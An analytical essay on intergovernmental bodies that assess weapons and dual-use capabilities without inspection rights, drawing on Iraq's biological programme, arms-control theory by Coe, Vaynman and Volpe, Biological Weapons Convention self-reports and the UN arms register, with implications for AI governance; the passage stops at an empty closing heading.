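# International bodies that assess security and dual-use capabilities without inspection powers: how they are designed, what they can credibly find, and whether they survive disputes

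## What an assessment body does, and what inspection would add

Governments that worry about one another's weapons often agree to exchange information about them, and they create international bodies to manage the exchange. Some of these bodies employ inspectors with a legal right to enter factories or military bases. An assessment body is an intergovernmental body that collects or assesses information on security capabilities without that right. It relies on what states report about themselves, what others can observe from a distance, and public sources.

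Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement comply with it. Monitoring is only the gathering, for example by seismometer, satellite or a camera at a factory gate. Verification also needs a commitment to hold the state to and a standard of evidence that the parties accept. UNIDIR and VERTIC set that standard below certainty, at a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act on it. An assessment body may therefore monitor a great deal without verifying anything, because its members never agreed on what would count as proof.

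Governments have now created international bodies to assess artificial intelligence (AI), including a United Nations scientific panel, but have not given them the right to inspect the companies that develop it. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, had already pointed out that a few firms, mostly American, held the safety expertise and computing power, which limited what the UN could oversee.

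### Five powers over information

At a minimum, an international body can host an exchange. It convenes the meeting, circulates the papers and gives governments a chance to question each other. The UN Disarmament Commission, to which every UN member belongs, works roughly this way, meeting once a year to discuss disarmament and produce reports.

Collecting declarations takes more administrative work. A declaration is a state's report on its own activities or holdings. A secretariat, the permanent staff who work for the organization rather than for one of its members, usually designs the form, sets the deadline and keeps the archive. Many such exchanges are confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce suspicion rather than prove compliance.

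An assessment body compares a declaration with other evidence, such as last year's declaration, trade records or satellite images. Governments often own the best images. A state may share some of what it collects through its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems), as the United States did when it lent a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft to UN inspectors in Iraq. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that an organization risks its impartiality if it comes to depend on one or two donors, and that donors hesitate to reveal what their systems can detect.

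An assessment body's power to publish findings in its own name is separate from its power to analyse information, because its secretariat may need members' permission to release anything. Many bodies work by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no member objects. Where that rule covers the text of a report, a member state may be able to block findings about itself.

The last power is on-site inspection, in which international staff with a legal right of entry visit a place to check it or its records. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear plants and materials in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the chemical industry and met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

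| Body | Hosts an exchange | Collects declarations | Assesses | Publishes its own findings | Enters sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPCW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with governments' approval | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention's support unit | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Yes | No | No | No | No |

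A body can hold a later power without the earlier ones, as the climate panel's row shows. The panel assesses published research instead of collecting declarations from states. This works because climate scientists can measure most of what they need without anyone's permission. The literature review *International AI Institutions* reports an objection to copying the panel for digital technology, which is that researchers in that field often cannot get access to the data.

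The right of entry also varies a good deal in strength. Under managed access, a host may cover equipment, switch off computers or confine inspectors to designated areas. Some treaties also let the host reject individual inspectors. A challenge inspection, which follows an accusation, goes ahead under a "red light" procedure unless the treaty's governing body votes to stop it, whereas a "green light" procedure requires a vote in favour. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that unrestricted "anytime anywhere" inspection is rarely achieved or even desirable.

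### Does this plant make vaccines or weapons?

Fermentation plants grow micro-organisms in tanks. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so it is dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Iraq owned several such plants in 1991, and their history is unusually well documented because the UN Security Council sent inspectors after the Gulf war. The inspectors' second organization, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), later recorded that history in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

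Iraq secretly built the Al Hakam plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad between March and December 1988, and produced botulinum toxin there from early 1989 and anthrax from 1990. In May 1991 it declared the site as a plant that would make vaccines or single-cell protein, a foodstuff grown from microbes. Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, was a real vaccine plant. A foreign company had built it to make foot-and-mouth vaccine, and Iraq briefly used it to make botulinum toxin in 1990.

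If the question comes up in a forum, governments can put it to Iraq, Iraq can answer "vaccines", and the record will include both the question and the answer. A similar dispute over the Soviet Union lasted thirteen years. Anthrax killed 64 people near Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the United States blamed a weapons plant there while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *Biological Inspections in Iraq* (2014), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounts that President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the country had kept an offensive biological programme.

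The staff of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have slightly more information than a bare forum would give them. States parties agreed to file annual returns that cover vaccine plants, so the staff could check whether Iraq had listed Al Dawrah, but not whether the entry was true. The staff's background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025), describes an office of four people with no international organization behind it. A state that suspects a breach has to ask the Security Council to investigate.

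No assessment body studied Al Hakam, but the Iraqi record allows a guess at what one could have said. In September 1991 the inspectors listed the site's odd features, and much of the list would have shown up in aerial photographs: air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style structures, widely spaced buildings, and a remote site built in a hurry. Analysts could have added that the economic case for making protein there was weak. Foreign suppliers knew that Iraq had tried to buy large fermenters in 1988, since their governments had refused the export licences. With all of this, an assessment body could reasonably have said that the site did not fit its declared purpose, but not what the tanks had held.

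Even that assumes somebody would have pointed the analysts to Al Hakam. Governments gave the UN inspectors tips about suspect sites, but according to UNMOVIC, none of the facilities inspected on those tips belonged to the biological programme, and neither Al Hakam nor Al Dawrah was among them. An outside analyst would have taken Al Dawrah for an ordinary vaccine plant, because it was of foreign design and built to make vaccine against a disease endemic in Iraq.

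The inspectors in Iraq had the right to enter any location without notice, conduct interviews, copy any record and take samples of any kind, which no ordinary inspectorate has. They still failed at first to prove that Iraq had made warfare agents at Al Dawrah or Al Hakam. They visited Al Dawrah from September 1991 onwards and recognized that it could produce such agents, but judged it legitimate because they saw no change to its original design. They did not sample its equipment extensively before 1995. They suspected Al Hakam from their first visit but had no proof. Iraq had used the months before they arrived to decontaminate its sites and prepare cover stories, and the one laboratory that analysed the samples from Al Hakam found no agent. The inspectors also reasoned that nobody would grow dangerous pathogens in a plant with such poor containment, but Iraq had accepted that risk.

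Import records did much to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. By 1995 the inspectors were comparing the amount of growth media, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, that Iraq had imported with the amount it could account for. Under this pressure Iraq admitted in July that it had produced agents in bulk at Al Hakam. In August Hussein Kamel, the minister who had controlled the programme, defected, and Iraq then admitted production at Al Dawrah as well. An assessment body could also obtain import figures, from the sellers, but the inspectors had the advantage that they could go back to the plant and its staff and insist on an explanation. After the admissions they took samples at Al Hakam's dump sites that showed raised levels of anthrax spores, and they supervised the destruction of the whole complex.

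UNMOVIC concludes that Iraq could not completely hide its programme from a comprehensive and intrusive inspection regime. An inspectorate has an interest in that conclusion, but UNMOVIC is easier to trust because it openly describes four years of misjudgement at Al Dawrah in the same document. It is harder to say how far the case applies elsewhere, because Iraq had just lost a war and accepted terms that no government would sign voluntarily. Even under those terms, the inspectors never established how much agent Iraq had made. UNMOVIC attributes the difficulty to the technology, since biological production equipment has no feature that points unambiguously to weapons work. It expected disposable production systems and self-cleaning equipment to make detection harder still. The International Science Council (2025) now calls facility inspections and lists of dangerous pathogens increasingly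 inadequate as means of verifying the ban. Inspection in this field provides better evidence and a way to press a state that gives poor answers, but it does not reliably answer the question about the plant.

### Existing and functioning

The commission that wrote this history had by then stopped inspecting Iraq. Its inspectors left in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, but it continued to exist in law and write reports for at least three more years. In June 2006 it still had an acting chairman and was sending the Security Council a summary of a 1,500-page technical compendium. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records the commission's disbanding in its 2008 yearbook.

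Some authors call an organization that exists in law but no longer does its main work a "zombie"; "dormant" is plainer. Estimates of how long international bodies last depend on whether dormant ones count as surviving. A researcher who counts an organization as surviving until its members dissolve it would include UNMOVIC in 2006, while one who counts inspections in Iraq would date its end to 2003. Founding treaties are much easier to count than work done, but the two methods can give very different survival rates for the same set of organizations.

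An organization can also end while its work continues, or because its work is done. In 1999 the newly created UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM, the commission that had carried out the inspections described above, and took over its tasks. A table of dissolved organizations would include UNSCOM, even though its mandate continued. Many Security Council members and inspectors had expected UNSCOM to need perhaps a year, and UNMOVIC recalls in its full compendium that they would have measured UNSCOM's success by its termination.

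Whether a body functions therefore depends on the job its members gave it. Meetings held, declarations received and reports issued are reasonable signs that an assessment body is working, while inspections are a sign only for a body that may carry them out. CBW Events, which follows the biological weapons meetings, acknowledges that the convention lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but still credits it with a major part in keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the same half-century without the treaty. The support unit's work is easier to check because it has to run the meetings and circulate the declarations, and has never been asked to catch violators.

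## Why states refuse inspection of dual-use technology

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed to admit inspectors, and governments negotiating over other weapons have mostly refused them too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that an inspector who can tell whether a state is cheating will often learn other things as well, some of them useful to an enemy. The paper calls this the trade-off between transparency and security. Even a government that keeps its promises may therefore refuse inspectors, although they cost very little compared with armies.

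### Enough to deter cheating, but not enough to help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B, that disagree over something they can divide. In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly step against it, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in new arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, B can try again in the next round, but A notices the attempt with probability τ. This probability is higher if B allows inspections or overflights, or reports on itself, than if A has only its national technical means.

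Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, while A tolerates this, arms in turn or attacks. Both would be better off if B refrained and A offered better terms in return. Such a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wₙᴮ − Vₚᴮ) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It equals what B gains by being newly armed (Wₙᴮ) instead of caught and punished (Vₚᴮ), multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. On the left, S is the surplus the two states share while the deal lasts. B loses it if the new weapons appear or if A detects a failed attempt. The factor δ, which is below one, discounts the future. Better monitoring raises the left-hand side, and τ̲ is the minimum level of monitoring at which cheating stops being worthwhile.

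If A can reach that level with its own satellites and spies, the two states can sign a deal without any inspection. Otherwise B has to open up, and openness also improves A's prospects in a war, because inspectors may recruit informants or note targets. Beyond a certain level of openness, τ̄ₒ, A would do better to use what it has learnt than to keep the agreement. More exactly, beyond that level A's payoff from attacking an open B, added to B's payoff from closing its doors and arming, exceeds everything there is to divide. A deal with inspectors is therefore possible only when

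τ̲ ≤ τ̄ₒ

Two states, A and B, can agree on inspection only if the openness needed to deter B from cheating is no more than B can safely allow. Suppose that deterring B takes a 70 per cent chance of detection, but A would rather attack once openness gives it a 50 per cent chance of detection. No level of access then satisfies both states, so they go on arming.

In this model, states could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed nothing the other side could use militarily, however strong the temptation to cheat. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why states fail to agree. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that the arming state in the model refuses inspection even when its rival already knows it is arming, because it wants to protect its position in a war. Refusing inspectors is thus weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

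The severity of the trade-off depends on where inspectors have to go. They can check a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs by visiting a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why Iran's nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

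### Iraq, the battleship treaties and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office had concealed the programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and relied on the office for his personal safety. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons.

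Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted any inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. Until 1995 Iraq was hiding a real biological programme, and it planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Fear for the regime explains why Iraq closed its palaces to inspectors much better than it explains the cover story at Al Hakam.

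The powers that met between the world wars had more success, but only at sea. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without providing for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one soon enough. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscription produced trained reserves and civil aircraft factories could switch to making bombers.

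Inspection would have worked on land and in the air. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the supervision was effective. Britain still refused inspection at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and inspectors would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little. Coe and Vaynman also checked whether governments had singled out offensive weapons for limits, and found little support for that in British and American records.

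The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but did so a few years later in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), once satellites could count missile silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to reach because it covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them in its own factories. Negotiators later settled on access to a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

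The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important places, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending it caused. The documents are better evidence because they record officials' fears during the negotiations.

### Which technologies make the trade-off worse

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) connects the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the size and appearance of the military and civilian versions, whether they share a production process, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it is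 high for cheap technology with many uses. A deal needs more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but wide integration makes each visit more damaging to the host, because inspectors see equipment and methods that it also uses elsewhere.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships: agreements that rely on each state's own intelligence |
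| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons since 1970: talks but no agreement |

Nuclear inspections are acceptable, on this account, because nuclear plants are separate from a state's other facilities, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and only a visit can establish which it is doing. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear secrets, but they did not mention any risk to the country's wider defences.

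Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used in both the military and civilian sectors and its uses in each are hard to tell apart. Their main example is the anti-satellite weapon. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would disclose too much. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments signed the second SALT agreement on missiles in June 1979, while one round was stalling, so general hostility cannot be the whole explanation.

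The paper tests the theory on 24 technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, and counts 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. By the paper's own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the paper treats its lack of verification as support for the theory.

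The theory's score is less impressive than it looks, partly because the theory can fit many outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest prospects" for technology that is hard to distinguish but narrow in use, and they count both the successful nuclear agreement and the failed missile freeze of 1964 as strong support. They also rate both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, narrow in military use and wide in civilian use, yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and group chemical technology with nuclear technology. The two ratings therefore cannot explain why governments gave the chemical ban an intrusive inspectorate and the biological ban none, which is the difference that matters most for the design of these bodies.

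The two studies, both co-written by Vaynman, also explain the missile agreements of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that the Soviet Union had moved its military missiles into silos and developed separate rockets for space exploration. Better satellites would make many kinds of weapons easier to monitor, while the Soviet changes did so only for rockets.

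Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and AI to spread through both armies and economies. They therefore think states would refuse to reveal their algorithms for fear of exposing much else. They suggest rules on behaviour instead of capabilities, but accept that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their data offer limited support for this forecast because the dataset excludes technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

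### When better analysis makes agreement harder

New monitoring instruments can ease this trade-off or make it worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) predicts that small, cheap satellites will make agreements more likely, because a state can watch from orbit without asking permission, but that AI will make them less likely overall. A host cannot know what a rival's software will extract from harmless-looking data, and the rival cannot reassure the host without revealing how the software works. The rival therefore lacks "demonstrable control", the ability to prove what it has and has not collected. A fixed camera provides a good deal of this control, because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp the picture is. A human inspector provides less, because inspectors remember what they saw even if the host confiscates their notes.

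*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation, and a joint secretariat checks the records of chip use. The records would show whether a run stayed within the rules. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and hiring data, they might also show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is and how fast it could mobilize. Better analysis would reveal more about both compliance and capabilities. A state that fears exposing its capabilities will supply less data, which leaves its rival less sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can then demand closer monitoring, which increases the first state's fear.

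Daley is less pessimistic than Vaynman and Volpe about the technology itself, because a large training cluster is a visible industrial site that needs power, cooling and scarce chips. Much therefore depends on whether an agreement covers computing or software. He proposes inspection methods that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected state check what information was passed on, as the INF sensor at the factory gate did. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would work against a determined state.

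The feedback loop is plausible, but no case has been documented so far. The first may come from the Biological Weapons Convention. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an announced plan to use AI to support compliance with the convention, and if Daley is right, some members will respond by reporting less. Assessment bodies should take the possibility seriously because they keep declarations for years, and a government has to consider what future software might find in them.

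### Trade secrets, domestic politics and plain reluctance

States have other reasons to keep inspectors out. Companies want to protect their processes, which Vaynman and Volpe's theory counts as a drawback of civilian integration. In the chemical weapons negotiations, industry pressed for limits on inspection to protect trade secrets. This shaped the inspections, but governments still agreed to an intrusive system. Commercial confidentiality also contributed to the failure of a verification protocol for biological weapons, but so, according to Daley, did disputes over biodefence and export controls. Secrecy about biodefence fits the trade-off well, while the dispute over export controls has little to do with what inspectors might see.

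Domestic politics is harder to separate from the theory. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off between transparency and security is severe, so each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, replies that politicians decide how much monitoring is adequate. In 1963, for example, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The INF case partly supports him, because Soviet missiles were no easier to inspect by 1987 but Soviet leaders had stopped believing their generals. Both thresholds in the model, how much monitoring is enough and how much is too much, are therefore partly political judgements, which makes them hard to measure before talks succeed or fail.

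Some governments may refuse inspection because they expect to win an arms race. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute heavy US and Chinese spending on AI to its potential to amplify a state's power. Coe and Vaynman's general reply to such explanations is that even a state that expects superiority should prefer to gain it by negotiation, which costs less than arming. This reply works if the weaker side can hand over in a settlement what the stronger side would have won by arming, but it is less convincing if the prize is a lasting monopoly that no rival would concede. Daley accepts that a leader who expected such a monopoly would have no incentive to join his monitoring scheme.

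The remaining explanation is that a state does not want to be bound. The model excludes this by assuming that both states always have something to gain from a deal. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the problem when they code early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral because other factors made limits unattractive. The best test is to offer inspections that protect the host's secrets. A government worried about espionage should then become more willing, as Washington and Moscow did over the INF Treaty, so one that still refuses probably does not want the limit.

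### A deliberate bargain or a leftover

In principle, an international inspectorate could remove the trade-off if its staff saw everything but reported only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman explain that governments doubt this because the inspectorate might be biased or a rival might infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the UN commission in Iraq. Any international body that asks for access now has to contend with that precedent.

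States disclose much less to a body without inspectors. In the model, even a voluntary report counts as a small degree of openness, but for most assessment bodies that degree is probably too low either to endanger members' security or to deter them from cheating. States therefore risk little by joining and have little military reason to leave, so such a body may be stable without restraining anyone.

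Sometimes states leave inspectors out because they do not need them. The naval treaties restrained battleship building without inspectors for over a decade, until politics in Germany and Japan changed. American officials accepted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 without verification provisions because they trusted their own intelligence to detect strategic weapons in orbit. The INF negotiators arranged for their inspections to end after a set period. An assessment body without inspection powers could reach firm conclusions about technology of this kind.

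Some agreements lack inspectors because states did not need them, and others because states could not agree on them. The negotiating record usually shows which. In 1932 the British Admiralty wrote that counting ships clearly required no inspection, whereas the members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a verification system and failed. Where states could not agree on inspectors, the evidence available from outside is also poor, for the same reason that the talks were difficult.

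## What states declare about themselves: biological research and conventional arms

In 1986, eleven years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, its members agreed to tell one another each year about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and related work. They aimed to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and these annual declarations remain the convention's only formal means of transparency.

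### The forms and the office that receives them

Experts from 39 member states met in 1987 to work out the forms, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). In 1991 the members added the questions that come closest to weapons work, and in 2011 they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, leaving the current six forms.

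| Form | What the government reports | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-containment laboratories and centres that specialize in relevant research | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Disease outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
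| G | Vaccine plants | 1991 |

What states declare depends largely on how the forms define it. Form G leaves out plants that make animal vaccines, so it would not have covered Al Dawrah, Iraq's foot-and-mouth vaccine plant. Russia has proposed adding such plants. It also wants a new form for military biological work on other countries' territory, and accuses the states that do such work of leaving it out of their returns. Proposals like this are hard to agree on because everyone can see which governments would have to make the new declarations.

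A government should send its return by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year, in any of the six UN languages. It decides whether the public may read the return or only other members, and in 2025 about 65 per cent chose members only. The support unit makes the return available on a website. The experts of 1987 wanted the UN to forward returns "in the form received", and the mandate members gave the unit in 2006 stays close to that. The unit may send reminders, keep the archive, help governments that ask and publish statistics on participation. It may not circulate a restricted return any further without permission, and its mandate does not authorize it to question the contents of a return.

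The unit's four staff (three until the members' 2022 conference) do this alongside their other work. Their chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates in August 2025 that the returns were not designed to assess compliance. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), he would not call them declarations, a word other weapons treaties use for statements that inspectors then check.

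### More returns, few readers

Members filed 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By early December 2025, 117 of the 189 members had filed for that year, which CBW Events (2025) counted as the sixth record year in a row. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. But only 67 governments met the 2025 deadline.

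Training explains part of the rise. Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events for 1,888 people, largely with donated money, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the donations stopped.

Far fewer governments seem to read the returns than submit them. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled the officials who handle the convention in their own countries, and about 60 answered. Only 7 per cent, or roughly four people, said they regularly read other members' returns, while 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever did. The sample was small and not random, but these officials have the most reason to read the returns.

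### What the Soviet Union reported

Russia told the same meeting in August 2025 that it had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987. The Soviet Union must therefore have filed its first returns while running the offensive programme that Yeltsin admitted in 1992, and those returns did not disclose it.

The early forms made concealment easy because, until 1991, they had no questions about offensive programmes, biodefence or vaccine plants. A Soviet official could list a laboratory on Form A and describe its work as permitted research, and other governments could not tell from the form that anything was missing.

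Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a microbiologist who defected to Britain in 1989. The programme was therefore already known when Russia, using the new Form F in its 1992 return, acknowledged offensive work up to March of that year. For years afterwards, the United States complained in its compliance reports that Russia's returns did not show what had become of the programme.

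The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) describes Russia and North Korea as known to have active offensive programmes. Russia denies having one. If the claim about Russia is right, a state has again filed every return while running a weapons programme. But the intelligence behind the claim is mostly secret, so outsiders cannot use it to check the returns.

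### When a self-report carries information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and their main example adapts easily to a government that reports on a weapons programme. In the adapted version, the programme's true size is between 0 and 1, with every size equally likely. A rival hears the report and prepares for the size it then expects. The government wants the rival to prepare for a programme smaller than the real one by an amount *b*.

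The government cannot credibly report an exact size, because the rival would assume that it had shaved something off. It may still be able to say "small" or "large". If every government with a programme below some size *x* says "small", the rival prepares for the average of those sizes, *x*/2. If it hears "large", it prepares for (1 + *x*)/2. A government whose programme is exactly *x* must find the two messages equally attractive, so the response it wants, *x* − *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

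x − b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ + 2b

When *b* is 0.1, the dividing line is 0.7. "Small" covers everything up to 0.7, and only governments with the largest programmes say "large", because they want their rival to underestimate them a little but still take them seriously. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the dividing line reaches 1, so every government says "small" and the rival learns nothing.

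A state that secretly breaks a ban wants others to believe that it has no programme, so it files the same kind of return as a state that complies.

A report tells the reader more when a dishonest state would find it costly to make. Let *G* be what a violator gains from a false return, *q* the chance that somebody exposes it, and *F* the extra penalty for having lied. The violator will lie if

G > qF

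Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty 50. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is 5 and the violator still gains by lying. At 30 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 15, which exceeds the gain. For the biological returns, both *q* and *F* are low. *q* is low because few people read the returns and they contain too little detail to judge compliance, a point on which CBW Events notes wide agreement. *F* is low because a government caught with a biological weapons programme would already be in such serious trouble that a false return would add little to it.

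In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that silence is very revealing if claims are easy to make and check. Under those conditions, a state with a spotless record discloses it. The state with the next-best record then has to disclose too, or others will assume its record is worse than it is, and so on until only the state with the worst record has a reason to stay silent. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the audience cannot tell whether a silent party has any information to disclose.

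Many members of the convention that do not file reports are probably unable rather than unwilling to do so. Officials have told the support unit that they lack staff, time before the April deadline, or the legal authority to demand data from other ministries. The states that rarely or never file have said little about their reasons. But after a good deal of training, the number of members that had never filed fell by 27 between 2020 and August 2025, which suggests that many had been unable to report.

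A member's failure to file is also weak evidence that it has a secret weapons programme. By early December 2025, 72 of the 189 members had filed nothing for the year. In a hypothetical case where six members had secret programmes and none of the six had filed, the other 66 non-filers, or 92 per cent, would still be innocent. The evidence is even weaker if some violators do file, as the Soviet Union did.

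### Two returns for one shipment

Arms exports are easier to check because two governments know about each sale. The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq built up a large army with imported weapons. Every year the UN asks governments to report their exports and imports of major weapons in seven categories, including battle tanks, combat aircraft and warships. A shipment should therefore appear in both the seller's report and the buyer's. UN staff publish the figures but do not reconcile them, so researchers do most of the comparing.

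The seller's and buyer's figures can differ even when neither government lied, because the seller may count a tank when it leaves in December and the buyer when it arrives in January. Governments also define a transfer differently. Many file no report. More than 100 reported in a typical year around 2000, and far fewer do now.

In September 2008 Somali pirates seized the *Faina*, a ship carrying 33 T-72 tanks from Ukraine to the Kenyan port of Mombasa. Ukraine and Kenya both said the tanks were for the Kenyan army, but American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 indicated that they were for the government of Southern Sudan. If Ukraine reported sending 33 tanks to Kenya and Kenya truthfully reported receiving none for its own forces, a researcher comparing the reports would see that something was wrong, but not where the tanks had gone. If Kenya instead reported receiving all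 33, the two reports would match even though both were false.

Comparing buyers' and sellers' returns therefore works best when only one government lies. It works less well when both conceal a transfer. In the *Faina* case, it took a pirate hijacking, the ship's papers and American intelligence to reveal the destination. Even so, a seller needs the buyer's cooperation to hide a shipment, while a government can hide a laboratory without another government's help.

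When a country makes weapons for its own forces, no foreign buyer reports them. The UN invites governments to include these purchases and their existing stocks in its Register of Conventional Arms, but nobody else files a matching figure. The same is true of much military spending, which South American governments later reported to one another. For a biological laboratory, the closest thing to a matching report is the supplier's sales record. Such records led the inspectors in Iraq to ask about missing growth media.

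### The case for filing anyway

Compiling a biological return can reveal gaps in a country's laws or in its knowledge of its own laboratories, but defenders of the returns do not usually claim that they catch cheats. CBW Events points out that the official who compiles one has to find out what other ministries and agencies are doing, and that these departments do not routinely talk to each other about the convention. Members have also agreed to name a contact person, so a foreign government with a question at least knows whom to ask.

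The returns also provide a baseline. The archive holds more than 2,300, going back to 1987. If a government lists a laboratory for ten years and then drops it, another member can ask why. A written return also puts a government's account on record. If the Soviet Union had denied offensive work in answer to a direct question in 1987, Russia's admission five years later would have shown every member that the answer was false.

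The contacts are the most reliable of these benefits because they do not depend on anyone's honesty. A baseline helps only if somebody consults it. Discussing the returns together would be an inexpensive remedy, and 77 per cent of the officials polled in 2024 saw value in doing so. Switzerland went further in August 2025 and supported letting the support unit report on what the returns contain as well as how many arrive. Iran wanted the text to make clear that the unit would not use publicly available information, which would rule out the comparison most likely to reveal an omission.

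### From the failed protocol to the promise of AI

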